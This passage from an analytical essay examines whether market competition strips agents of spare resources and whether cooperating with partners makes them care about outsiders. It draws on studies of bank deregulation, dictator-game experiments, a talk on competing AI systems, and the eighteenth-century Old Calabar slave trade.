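Now suppose that new banks open and cut their charges, so that each bank has only 115 for its clerks. The bank that employs women still makes 15, but the one that employs men loses 5. Its owner can avoid a loss by replacing three of the men with women, which leaves him a profit of 1. If the amount falls to 100, he can break even only by employing women alone.

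Banks looking for cheaper clerks would also bid up women's pay. Once it matched men's, an owner would lose no money by hiring only men. Competition removes only prejudice that costs money, so it could end unequal pay and still leave some workplaces closed to women.

Until the 1970s, only twelve American states let banks open branches anywhere in the state. Restrictions in the other states protected established banks from newcomers. States lifted these restrictions at different times over the next 25 years, which made banking an unusually good test of the effects of competition. In *The Division of Spoils*, Black and Strahan (2001) asked whether protected banks had shared their extra profits with their staff, and whether men had received more than their share.

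The timing matters because bank pay was rising throughout the country, from about $30,000 a year in 1976 to about $40,000 in 1996, adjusted for inflation. Simply comparing wages before and after the reforms would therefore wrongly suggest that competition had raised them. Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, explains that the two economists instead used survey data on full-time workers from 1977 to 1997 to measure how much bank wages changed relative to other wages in states that had deregulated. They then subtracted the corresponding change in states that had not.

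After deregulation, men's wages in banking fell by about 12 per cent and women's by only 3 per cent. The share of managers who were women rose by about 4 percentage points, roughly a tenth of its average level. Banking's share of each state's workers did not fall significantly, so the wage cuts were probably not due only to banks needing fewer people.

These results fit Becker's theory well. Protected banks had spent part of their profits on favoring men, and could no longer afford to when competitors arrived. Cyert and March would have counted the men's extra pay as slack. But men might have received more because they bargained harder, in which case the banks had less surplus than it seems and spent less of it on prejudice. Bargaining explains the rise in women managers less well, since banks that only wanted to cut men's pay had no need to promote women. Women's pay rose by about a tenth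 relative to men's, but it was still lower than it would have been without deregulation.

Black and Elizabeth Brainerd found a similar pattern in manufacturing between 1977 and 1994. They compared how rising imports affected industries that a few large firms had dominated and industries that were already competitive. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of imports reduced the pay gap between similar men and women by about 6.6 per cent more in the concentrated industries. Across manufacturing as a whole, however, imports lowered women's pay relative to men's. Black explains that imports tend to compete with less skilled workers, so trade can hurt women if they hold more of those jobs, even while it makes discrimination more expensive.

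Bidner and Sand (2016) give a reason to be careful with such evidence. When deregulation lowers wages in trucking, men who work in shops lose more than women do, because men are more likely to have a trucking job to fall back on (in bargaining theory, their disagreement point gets worse). The pay gap in shops may then narrow even if no shopkeeper has become less prejudiced or less able to afford prejudice, so a narrowing gap does not prove that competition has reduced discrimination. This objection is weaker against Black and Strahan, who studied pay in the deregulated industry itself and allowed for changes in other wages in the same state.

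Competition can remove some of the surplus that firms spend on their owners' preferences. But the evidence also shows that many banks had such a surplus for decades and kept it for as long as the law kept competitors out.

### What managers do with unexpected money

Even a firm in a competitive business sometimes receives unexpected money. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, studied American companies that had won or settled lawsuits. They started with 110 companies in newspaper indexes for 1980 to 1986 and kept the 11 that had received a large sum for something that no longer affected their business, such as a rival's past misconduct in a market the company had since left.

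The median award, after taxes and legal fees, was worth 22 per cent of the firm's assets. Most of the firms had poor prospects. Investors valued the median firm at about half the book value of its assets, which suggests that it had few good uses for more capital. Managers acting purely for the owners would have returned most of the money by paying dividends, buying back shares or reducing debt.

Most did something else. The median firm did not increase its dividends, and it borrowed more than before. It spent about as much buying other businesses as it had won in court. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business. UNC, a uranium company, began training pilots and repairing turbines. Over three years, the top three executives of the median firm received extra pay worth 16 per cent of the award. Several firms did buy back shares, but mainly from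 large shareholders who might have challenged the managers.

The purchases often went badly. DASA got rid of two of its three new businesses within two years. On the study's simplest measure, the median firm was worth $31 million less after three years than it would have been if it had put the money it spent on research, equipment and acquisitions into an investment that paid 10 per cent.

Blanchard and his colleagues conclude that the managers wanted above all to keep their firms independent and themselves in charge. To their surprise, the three firms that made no significant acquisitions all merged with other companies within three years. A firm that holds cash attracts buyers, whose managers can then waste the money themselves. Competition for control of companies may therefore have made managers who kept the money safe more likely to lose control than those who spent it on doubtful acquisitions.

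If managers had to spend the cash to keep their jobs, some of it was part of their upkeep and not surplus. But keeping their jobs did not require them to buy oil wells rather than, for instance, a chain of clinics. Blanchard and colleagues say their sample is too small to settle much, and they chose it for the size of the awards. A windfall also does not show that a firm has a surplus every year. Still, several of these firms were losing money before the award, and even they had a large sum to use mostly as their managers wished.

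### How surplus survives competition

Competitors can also agree to stop competing. Suppose that *n* traders sell the same goods and could earn 100 a season between them by keeping the price high. Each gets 100/*n*. A trader who undercuts the others takes the whole 100 once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Keeping to the agreement pays at least as well when

(100/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 100,

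which means that *n* can be no larger than 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, as many as ten traders can keep the price high by the kind of threat that kept A and B honest.

The traders' customers pay for this, and the traders can spend the proceeds however they like. Their cooperation creates the surplus that, according to the selection argument, will disappear. Traders who are good at keeping promises to each other can maintain such agreements more easily. They also need some way to keep newcomers out, such as a law like the old branching rules, control of a harbour, or an armed guard. A conqueror can take its rivals' resources, and may then have no rivals left to outgrow it. This supports premise 3 but is bad for C, since A could get its surplus by attacking C.

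Where competition does reduce profits, the money may go to someone else who is free to spend it. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* reports that better banks grew at the expense of worse ones after deregulation, as the selection argument predicts. Loan losses and operating costs fell sharply, and the banks passed most of the savings on to borrowers as lower interest rates. A borrower who pays 5 less in interest can give the 5 to a hospital, spend it on a monument or burn it. If the borrower is a firm with many rivals, it may have to pass the 5 on to its own customers. The savings eventually reach households, which don't usually go under because they gave money to charity. Their surplus would disappear only if the population grew until everyone lived at subsistence, like the rats on Alexander's island.

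### Saving first and spending later

The selection argument also depends on the assumption that an agent with goals other than growth will spend on them now. A patient agent might reinvest everything for as long as that brings in more to spend later. At 10 per cent a season, 10 grows to about 1,174 in 50 seasons, so a trader who wants hospitals that cost 10 each can build one today or 117 after 50 seasons. A trader who wants to burn villages, at the same cost each, has the same choice and the same reason to wait. While they wait, both behave exactly like a trader who wants only growth.

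Traders that do not wait can also save at the same rate for different ends. Suppose that a trader values each doubling of its spending equally, so that spending *c* in a season is worth ln *c* to it, and that it discounts later seasons by δ as before. It then does best to spend a fraction 1 − δ of its wealth every season, whatever return it earns on the rest. With δ = 0.98 it spends 2 per cent. This fraction does not depend on what the trader buys, so a trader that builds hospitals and one that burns villages will grow equally fast if they have the same δ. Both will grow more slowly than a trader with δ = 0.99, which spends only 1 per cent, so this kind of competition favours patient traders almost regardless of what they want.

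Competition puts some goals at a disadvantage. Someone who wants to build the largest possible monument can wait 50 seasons, but someone who wants to feed people who are hungry this winter cannot, because those people will be dead by then. If traders with urgent goals keep spending while the others save, people with less urgent goals will own a growing share of all wealth. The selection argument may then be right that competition makes some uses of surplus less likely, including some of the kindest.

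Waiting also works only if the trader can eventually stop. If rivals would ruin anyone who paused to build a hospital, a trader who planned to save for 50 seasons will have to keep saving indefinitely, and might come to value wealth for its own sake in the meantime. The plan therefore depends on competition easing or ending. That could happen because there was nothing left to expand into, because one trader had become too strong to challenge, or because all the traders had agreed to leave one another alone. Traders who had saved for different ends would then begin to spend differently.

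### Spending as a display of strength

Some spending that looks like a free choice may be necessary to compete. Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that rich people gain standing by visibly wasting money, since only the rich can afford to. Hanson applies a similar idea to art. In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)*, he describes art as roughly "impressive things that are hard to do" with little other purpose.

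Suppose partners give better terms, worth 12, to a trader they believe to be strong. A monument costs 10. A strong trader can pay from its own funds, but a weak one would have to borrow, which would raise the cost to 15. The strong trader gains 2 by building the monument and the weak one would lose 3, so partners who see a monument can infer that its builder is strong. The 10 the strong trader spends is therefore not surplus, because it needs to spend it to get the better terms.

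If most lavish spending is like this, agents have less surplus than they appear to have. But the calculation would be the same for anything else that is visible and costs a strong trader 10 and a weak one 15, whether that is a hospital, a bonfire of silk or an expedition to burn C's village. The need to look strong explains why A spends the money, but not what A spends it on. Among displays that impress partners equally, A will choose the one it likes best for its own sake, as premise 4 claims.

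Different displays often won't impress partners equally, however. People in one city may see only towers as signs of strength, and people in another only feasts. Partners may also care about more than A's wealth. A hospital might suggest that A is also generous, and a burnt village that A is dangerous to cross, so A's choice again depends on what its audience values. Useful projects can also be weaker signals. A weak trader might build a mill because it will pay for itself, but only a trader with money to spare would build a useless tower. This gives A some reason to prefer waste to a hospital that also earns fees, but it hardly narrows the choice among kinds of waste.

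### If competition removed everything

Suppose, despite all this, that competition did take all the money an agent didn't need to survive. Agents would then have no surplus, so the question of how they use it would not arise. C would be safe from a trader who wanted to burn its village for pleasure, because the trader couldn't afford to, but nobody could afford to dig C a well either.

C would still be in danger whenever harming it was profitable. If A's rivals could cut their costs by 1 a season by seizing C's water, A would have to seize it too or go out of business, even if A did not want to. Even partners would be safe only from harm they could detect. *Moloch*, a discussion of Alexander's essay, quotes his example of coffee growers who discover a pesticide that increases their harvest and makes their customers sick. As long as the customers do not know about the pesticide and the government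 has not banned it, growers who refuse to use it will be outcompeted by those who do.

In Becker's theory, competition helps people whom employers dislike because they have work to sell, and a prejudiced employer loses money by refusing it. C has nothing to sell, so competition doesn't help it in this way. In a market with no surplus, a trader who gave up 1 a season to leave C its water would fail for the same reason as the employer who paid 20 to avoid hiring women.

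## Whether those who cooperate come to care about others

Under premise 4, A ranks the uses of its last 10 only by its final goals, and cooperating does not itself supply those goals. But a life spent cooperating may shape them. After thirty years of keeping its word to B and a hundred others, A might have come to like people in general, or to hate hurting them. It would then leave C's village alone even if no partner cared or was watching.

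Those who cooperate could come to care about others in two ways. Over many generations, competition might favour creatures that feel affection and want fairness, because they make good partners. Within one lifetime, people might form habits while cooperating and keep them even when nobody rewards it.

If A comes to care even slightly about outsiders, that could rule out the worst uses of its surplus, though A could still ignore C the rest of the time. Suppose A values each unit of C's welfare at *w*. Burning the village is worth 4 to A and reduces the villagers' welfare by 100, so A will spare them if 100*w* is more than 4, which only requires *w* to exceed 0.04. Now suppose A can use its surplus to build either a hospital worth 30 to the villagers or a monument worth 12 to itself. A will build the hospital only if *w* exceeds 0.4.

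### Why competition might favour kindness

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk from December 2025, the AI researcher Millidge (2026) asks what would happen to human values if trillions of AI systems competed with one another. Alexander's rats suggest that those values would disappear, because a rat that makes art has less time to look for food. Millidge objects that humans, like every other species, evolved under this kind of competition. If it removed everything except the drive to survive and multiply, nobody would feel love or curiosity today. He also notes that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, so its advantage shrinks.

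Millidge thinks kindness evolved because individuals who cooperate can overpower those who fight alone, so selection favours feelings that hold groups together. Affection leads animals to help friends who will later help them, and anger leads people to punish cheats. He thinks even envy is useful, because it helps to stop any one member from becoming strong enough to ignore the rest. Societies then turn such feelings into ideals they can teach, like charity, duty and justice. He similarly explains liberalism as a technique that lets people with different beliefs work together, and says that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

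On this account, values also let agents decide with less thought, like the shortcuts that Levine and colleagues describe. A rule against stealing summarizes many calculations about who will retaliate, so a trader who follows it may spare C without considering whether C can retaliate.

Millidge expects little good from surplus, which he calls slack. He argues that agents under less pressure drift at random and, because most departures from the optimum are bad, end up with strange things they do not even value. If so, A's kindness would come from the competition it had faced, and years of plenty would tend to wear it away. The talk offers no evidence for this step, and an agent can drift away from what helps it survive without drifting away from what is good. A trader loses ground to its rivals whether it spends its last 10 on a hospital for C or on a fire. Drift in biology also takes generations,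 whereas A can keep its existing tastes and spend more on them.

Millidge expects cooperative values to develop only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain a bully. They must also gain from dealing with each other, meet repeatedly, remember what others did and communicate well. Cheating has to be possible, since otherwise nobody would need values that discourage it, but agents must not be able to calculate the best moment to cheat. C is much weaker than A and has no dealings with it. The theory can explain why A's ancestors came to care about people like B, but not why selection would have extended that care to people like C.

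He is unsure whether AI systems would meet these conditions. Some might be far more powerful than the rest. They might read each other's minds so well that cheating became impossible, or merge instead of trading. If they could calculate in every case whether defecting would benefit them, they might go on cooperating on that basis, without having values in the ordinary sense.

Competition between groups might also have favoured hostility to outsiders. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated groups whose members could be generous to one another or selfish, and hostile to other groups or tolerant. Under conditions they thought likely around the end of the last ice age, neither generosity nor hostility would have lasted alone, but the two could spread together because hostile groups started wars and groups with generous members won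 them. The simulation can only show what may have happened, but its mechanism is close to Millidge's, in which people who band together overpower those who don't.

### Friendship and useful friendliness

The longest criticism in the comments under Millidge's talk is about the kind of caring that competition produces. The commenter distinguishes wanting friendship for its own sake from being friendly because it helps with something else. People who are friendly for the second reason may work out each time that friendliness is useful, or they may rely on a habit formed when they worked it out earlier. The commenter thinks Millidge confuses such habits with real values.

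The commenter gives examples of how easily people drop such habits. As a child, the commenter learned to ask their parents for rides, and stopped almost as soon as this no longer served them well. They used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when someone suggested a better one. If they had to wear high heels, they would immediately change how they had walked for decades. Someone who cooperates out of habit may take a little longer than someone who is always calculating to notice that they would gain by betraying an ally, but will then do it. A love of friendship for its own sake, which the commenter thinks evolution built into people, is much more robust.

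C's safety may therefore depend on which of these A has. If A merely has a habit of avoiding arson, a strong wish to burn the village would make A reconsider it. But if A hates cruelty for its own sake, learning that cruelty is safe for A will not change its mind.

A second commenter added that in real friendship affection comes first and leads to cooperation, which reverses Millidge's order. Both orders could be right about different periods. Affection may have spread because it helped people's ancestors cooperate, and it now makes their descendants cooperate. In that case cooperation did give A some of its final goals, contrary to premise 4, but long before A met B. Trading with B need not give A any new final goals.

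Millidge agreed with much of the criticism. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not do so systematically. He also accepted that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans or lead to values people would consider good. Someone asked whether competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power, since humans have treated other species badly. Another reader pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world containing only companies would be dead.

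People can care about those who could never repay them. They grieve for pets and feel sorry for characters in novels. Faces, cries and stories seem to trigger these feelings without people calculating who might be useful. C may therefore benefit more if A sees the villagers than if A only reads about them in its accounts.

### What sixty societies praise

If cooperation shaped human values, people everywhere should admire cooperative behaviour. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested this using anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. They used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting what others already possess. They predicted that every culture would consider all seven good.

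Of the 962 moral judgements of these seven behaviours in the records, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a show of strength. The records did not mention every behaviour in every society, but most of the seven appeared in most societies, and no region stood out.

None of the seven values is kindness to outsiders. C might benefit from respect for possession, but a society can condemn theft from neighbours and praise theft from strangers, and we can't tell from the general finding whose possessions people respected. Some of the other values could even count in favour of the fire. Curry and colleagues expect people to call it good to favour their own group, and a raid on C's village could show both loyalty and courage. Curry and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which 90 of 168 societies considered it legitimate for a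 family to take vengeance as a group, and 38 considered it a duty.

Curry and colleagues discuss thieves who loyally help each other rob a bank. On their theory, people condemn cooperation only when it damages a larger form of cooperation, as the robbery does by hurting the many people who depend on the bank. But C contributes nothing to anyone in the market, so burning its village damages no larger cooperation. Many people would still condemn the fire, so their morality contains something that the theory leaves out.

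People may also praise behaviour they don't practise themselves. Everyone gains when others are brave and return favours, so a selfish person has good reason to praise people who do these things.

### Giving when nobody can repay it

Economists have measured how much people give when they gain nothing by it. In *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (1994), Robert Forsythe, Joel Horowitz and colleagues compared two games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum such as $10. The other can accept or refuse, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Most proposers offered about half. In the dictator game, the second player must take whatever the first offers. With $10 to divide, about a fifth of the dictators gave nothing, another fifth gave half, and the average gift was a little under a quarter. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain around half of the generosity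 in the ultimatum game.

The dictators might still have cared what the experimenters thought of them. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and colleagues hid each dictator's choice from the experimenters in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994). Each dictator took away an envelope that held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of the same size, removed ten pieces of paper in private, and sealed the rest for a stranger in another room. A few envelopes held only blank slips, so an envelope returned without money did not show that the dictator had kept any. About two thirds of the dictators left no money, and fewer than one in ten left $4 or more.

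A is in much the same position if it is certain that nobody will talk about the fire. The experiment suggests that much apparent kindness to strangers is concern for reputation, as we would expect from premise 2. But a third of the dictators left something for a stranger who would never know their identity.

Christoph Engel combined more than 600 versions of the game, with over 20,000 dictators, in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011). The dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money on average, and more when the recipient seemed deserving. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything. The money is close to surplus in A's sense, because dictators owe none of it to anybody. People make very different choices even within a single version of the game, where everyone has the same incentives. This fits the claim in premise 4 that final goals determine how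 agents use their surplus.

However, the gifts may not measure how much dictators care about the recipient. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List gave each player $5 and the dictator another $5. The dictator could give any part of the extra $5 to the other player, and about 70 per cent of dictators gave something. When List also let dictators take up to $1 from the other player, only about 35 per cent gave. When they could take all $5, one in ten gave and many took everything.

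This should not have happened if dictators just wanted the other player to have a bit more, because someone who would rather give $2 than nothing should like taking $5 even less. More likely, many of them wanted to do what a decent person would do in the situation. That meant giving something when they could only give, but when they could also take, it was enough to leave the other player's money alone or take only part of it.

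In another version, both players had earned their money by working, and about two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took anything. This suggests that many people will leave a stranger's property alone even when they would give the stranger nothing, which is encouraging for C, whose villagers built their own houses. In the example with the hospital and the fire, such people would behave as if *w* were between 0.04 and 0.4.

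The sums in these experiments were small, and most of the participants were students. The recipient was usually another person the experimenters had invited, so dictators had some reason to think the recipient mattered to somebody. The experiments also don't show whether cooperating had made anyone generous. To test that, researchers have to vary how much people cooperate first.

### Habits learned under rules that reward cooperation

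Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand did this in *Habits of Virtue* (2016). Their participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. For some participants, each game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted eight rounds on average and cooperating could earn more than cheating. For the others the chance was 1 in 8, so most games ended after one round and cheating earned more. This chance works like the discount factor δ, which had to be at least 1/2 for A and B to stay honest.

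Everyone then played one-off games with strangers, including the dictator game. People who had played the long games were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness. So a short period in which cooperation benefited people affected how much they gave away afterwards, when cooperating no longer benefited them.

The effect appeared mainly among people who tended to rely on intuition in a separate reasoning test. This fits Millidge's idea that people turn the lessons of cooperation into simple rules. It also fits his critic's view that such rules are fragile, since people who stopped to think seem to have noticed that the new games were different.

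A later experiment by Antonio Arechar, Maryam Kouchaki and Rand suggests that the habit fades quickly. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games Played in the Laboratory* (2018), they moved people from games likely to continue to games likely to end right away. Cooperation stayed unusually high in the first few short games and then fell. But these people had a reason to stop cooperating that A does not have with C, because their partners could cheat them. Nobody would punish or reward A for continuing to be kind.

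In *From Good Institutions to Generous Citizens* (2017), Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand had 516 people play a public goods game, in which members of a group can each pay into a fund that benefits all of them. In some groups, a central mechanism punished people who paid in too little. People from those groups later gave a little more in a dictator game, where one person decides how much money to give another, but they were not significantly more willing to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly. C would benefit from both the generosity and the willingness to punish.

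*Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs* (2021), by Florian Engl, Arno Riedl and Roberto Weber, gives the clearest estimate of how much cooperation in one setting spills over into another. Groups played two identical public goods games, and in some groups a rule enforced contributions in one of them. Contributions to the other game also rose, by as much as 30 to 40 per cent of the increase in the game with the rule.

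That is a large effect, but the people who benefited belonged to the same group. The rule also changed what they expected of one another. Someone may pay into a fund because others will probably do the same, without having come to care about them more. That expectation could not lead A to help C, because C has nothing to pay in.

These experiments measured people's behaviour within a single session. A career in trade might have stronger effects, since A would have decades to form its habits. But good enforcement can also make honesty less necessary. Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn and colleagues studied this in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (2017). The Kuba Kingdom, founded in central Africa in the seventeenth century, had courts, police and taxes, while its neighbours had much weaker states. When given chances to cheat for small sums, descendants of the kingdom's subjects cheated more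 than descendants of its neighbours. Parents may have made less effort to teach honesty when the state enforced it. Other differences between the populations could also have contributed, although the researchers chose people whose ancestors had lived close to the border.

### Whether trade improves morals

In 1748 Montesquieu wrote that commerce goes together with gentle manners, and defenders of markets have often repeated the idea. In *Trust, Trade, and Moral Progress*, Anomaly (2017) argues more precisely that market exchange tends to make people trustworthy. By this he means that they are disposed to keep their commitments, and to think they ought to, without weighing the advantages each time. He gives the example of a married woman, tempted by a colleague, who trains herself to imagine how betrayed her husband would feel until the temptation weakens. A trader might likewise stop considering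 cheating, and find better partners as a result.

Anomaly accepts that some people do well by only seeming trustworthy. He thinks this is difficult where people deal with each other repeatedly and news of cheating spreads. He blames most of the remaining opportunities for it on poor legal institutions or on poor information that legal institutions could improve.

If he is right, trade can give A something close to a new final goal, but that goal, like the sincere feelings in Frank's account, need not extend to C. Anomaly distinguishes this disposition from trustworthiness as the economist Deirdre McCloskey describes it, which includes not being greedy and having the generosity that C needs.

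Some field evidence suggests that people who rely more on markets are fairer to strangers. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran dictator and ultimatum games in 15 societies, including groups of hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers. Offers were larger in places where households bought more of their food. The recipients were anonymous, but they came from the same community. People may therefore have learned to be fair to neighbours they did not know personally, which is very different from being fair to C.

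Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco studied a situation closer to C's case in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (2023). Their 543 participants lived in 13 villages in Greenland, where some people earn their living in the market and others live largely by hunting and fishing for themselves. Participants could secretly break a rule to benefit themselves at someone else's expense. Those who took part in the market broke it less, and were about as honest towards people from elsewhere as towards people from their own village. The others were more honest towards fellow villagers.

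This is the best evidence that trade can lead people to care about a wider range of others, because it compares neighbours who differ in how much they trade. Childhood background, income and religion did not explain the difference. But people were not randomly assigned to market work, and those already at ease with strangers may have been more likely to choose it. The participants also had little to gain from dishonesty and no quarrel with the people it would hurt.

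### When the trade itself does the harm

Markets might also make people more willing to hurt third parties. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in *Morals and Markets* (2013) with unneeded laboratory mice that would otherwise have died. Some participants chose between €10 and saving a mouse, and 46 per cent took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20. If they agreed on a price, the mouse died. Of these sellers, 72 per cent were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less, as were 76 per cent of sellers in markets with several buyers and sellers.

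The mouse was strictly an outsider, and the two traders cooperated at its expense. Seeing others make such deals may have made the deals seem normal, and each trader could share the blame with a partner. But the traders also had several rounds to reach an agreement, while the people who chose alone decided once.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir investigated this difference in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023). They found that people who faced the choice repeatedly became more willing to do harm even without a market, so repetition rather than trade seems to account for the decline. That makes markets less to blame, but A will also face many chances to harm C over a lifetime, and C is harmed if A takes even one of them.

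In an earlier paper, *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao ran an experiment in which firms could make either a cheap product that took money from a third person or a more expensive one that did less harm. In Switzerland, many buyers kept paying extra for the less harmful product, even when competition among sellers increased. The harmful product was significantly more common in China, although outside the market Chinese participants had shown as much concern for others as Swiss participants. In both countries, people showed less concern for the third person when buying than when they made a similar choice alone.

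Such results vary a lot with the details of the experiment. Christoph Huber and colleagues therefore asked many research teams to design a test of whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 people online. *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023) reports that competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results differed so much between designs that a single experiment is weak evidence of whether markets make people behave better or worse.

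Cooperation can also make dishonesty easier. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs of people roll dice in private for 20 rounds. The first player reported a number, and the second saw it before rolling and reporting. If the two reports matched, each player received that number in euros. Honest pairs would match in about 17 per cent of rounds, but these pairs reported matches in 82 per cent. People who worked alone and rolled for both players reported matches in 55 per cent, so they also lied, but less.

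The players trusted each other and divided the proceeds fairly, but the money came from a research budget. The result shows that people can satisfy a partner's expectations of loyalty by breaking a rule that protects a third party. It doesn't show that they would have lied as often to take money from a poor family, because a research budget cannot suffer.

In *Ethical Free Riding* (2018), Jörg Gross, Margarita Leib and colleagues let players in such a game choose whether to keep their partners. Dishonest players looked for partners who would lie too. Honest players did not lie, but they tended to stay with partners who did, and profited from it. This weakens the hope that partner choice will protect outsiders. B may be too decent to burn a village but still be content to do business with A, who burns one, especially if B gets a share.

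### Who benefits from the change

These experiments support a modest version of the hope that cooperation improves people. When cooperation benefits them, people become more generous for a while, and this can extend to a stranger who cannot return the favor. The effect is largest when the beneficiary belongs to the same group. No experiment described here has shown that the generosity would persist in someone who strongly wished to harm another person or could profit greatly from doing so, and either may be true of A.

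Salma Mousa tested outside the laboratory how far goodwill spreads in *Building Social Cohesion between Christians and Muslims through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (2020). The Islamic State had driven Christians from their homes, and many of those who returned distrusted their Muslim neighbours. Mousa recruited Christian amateur football teams and randomly assigned each either extra Muslim players or extra Christian players. After a two-month season, Christians who had played with Muslims were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were more likely to train with Muslims.

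The change therefore lasted, and it extended to Muslims they had not played with, but it hardly went beyond football. Christians from the mixed teams were not significantly more likely to visit a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul or to attend a social event for both communities. C's villagers have never worked or played with anyone in the market, so A's goodwill would have to extend even further to include them.

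## Trade built on trust and the enslavement or killing of outsiders

Experimenters cannot offer people a fortune for harming a stranger, but merchants and governments have often had that chance. Some took it while dealing very reliably with one another. What their conduct shows about the use of surplus depends on whether the harm made or lost them money.

Suppose A spends 1 to burn C's village and clear land worth 6. This profitable atrocity shows that A's honesty towards B does not protect C, but it is weak evidence of how A would spend its surplus, because A might still use the profit to build a hospital. Now suppose the land is worthless and A spends 10 of its surplus to burn the village because it wants the village gone. This is direct evidence of what an agent can do with surplus. A rough test is whether A would have spared the village if burning it had brought in nothing.

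By this test, slave traders and the conquerors of the Banda Islands mostly harmed people for profit. Britain's later campaign against the slave trade cost money, so it is better evidence of what people do with resources they could have kept.

### Relatives left as security

Old Calabar was a cluster of trading towns on the Cross River, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria. In the eighteenth century its Efik merchants sold captives to British slave ships for cloth, copper, weapons and alcohol. They bought most of these captives from traders further inland and needed the British goods to pay for them. A captain therefore had to hand over part of his cargo and then wait, sometimes for months, for the people he had paid for, although no court had authority over both sides.

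Suppose a captain advances a merchant goods worth 100. If the merchant delivers the captives, he makes 30 and the captain makes 40. If he keeps the goods, he gains 100 and the captain loses 100. A captain who expects this will advance nothing, and neither will earn anything. In *Trust in God*, Prange (2005) describes the same problem in the Saharan slave trade as a one-sided prisoner's dilemma, since only the person who receives the goods can cheat.

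*Trust, Pawnship, and Atlantic History* (Lovejoy and Richardson, 1999) describes how merchants at Old Calabar got round the problem by leaving relatives or servants, known as pawns, as security. The captain returned the pawns if the captives arrived on time. Otherwise, he could sail away with the pawns and sell them as slaves.

Schelling studied this kind of self-binding. If losing his son would be as bad for the merchant as losing 80, keeping the goods brings him only 20, so he does better to deliver them and make 30. In this example, any pawn worth more than 70 to him is enough. The pledge works mainly because the son is worth far more to his father than to anyone else. The captain might be able to sell the son for only 25, so the captain would still lose heavily if the merchant defaulted.

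Captains could cheat too, for example by leaving with pawns before the debt was due. Ekpe was a men's society that had begun as a religious group and taken over much of the work of government. If a merchant defrauded a captain, Ekpe could sell the merchant and his family into slavery. It also sometimes stopped ships from leaving with pawns on board. Lovejoy and Richardson found that captains were wary of carrying off the relatives of leading merchants. A captain who had to sail might pass such a pawn to another ship in exchange for slaves or for a less important pawn.

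The trade was very large, though it is hard to say how much of it depended on these pledges. The Bight of Biafra, the coast that includes Old Calabar, supplied only a small share of the captives who crossed the Atlantic before the 1740s. By the end of the century it supplied nearly a fifth, and British ships carried almost nine in ten of them. *Slave Trading as a Corporate Criminal Conspiracy* (Sweet, 2023) reports that the captain of one Liverpool ship, the *Dobson*, dealt with 54 Old Calabar traders over six months in 1769 and 1770 and took on 565 captives.

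A pawn and a captive on the same ship were equally unable to resist the captain. But the pawn had a family in town that could refuse to trade and a society that could detain the ship, while the captive's relatives were usually far inland and had no dealings with the captain. The captive was an outsider in the strict sense, and the care that merchants and captains took with pawns did not protect him.

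### The killing of trading partners

In August 1767 trade at Old Calabar had almost stopped. Two of its towns, Old Town and New Town, were blocking each other's canoes, and several large ships were waiting for captives. Sweet describes how Ambrose Lace, a Liverpool captain, plotted with captains from Bristol and London to break the deadlock. They invited the Robin Johns, who ruled Old Town, to peace talks on board the ships, and the Bristol captains promised the Robin Johns safety.

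The rival families had supper together on Lace's ship. Old Town's king gave a woman as a wife to Willy Honesty, a leader from nearby Creek Town who was allied with New Town. The next morning the crews attacked their guests and fired on their canoes. New Town's men joined in, and together they killed nearly 400 people.

The Robin Johns had traded with Bristol for decades and were not outsiders. This history made them easier to trap, presumably because it led them to believe the invitation. The captains also had to rely on one another to carry out the plot. One Bristol captain, whose ship was already full, did not take part.

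Nobody who mattered to Lace's business punished him for it. Between 1760 and 1767, 34 Liverpool ships traded at Old Calabar. In the next eight years, 78 did, and Sweet attributes the increase to the alliance between Lace and Willy Honesty. Bristol lost most of its trade there because its partners were dead, enslaved or ruined. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter an agent that can destroy its partner first and has another partner ready.

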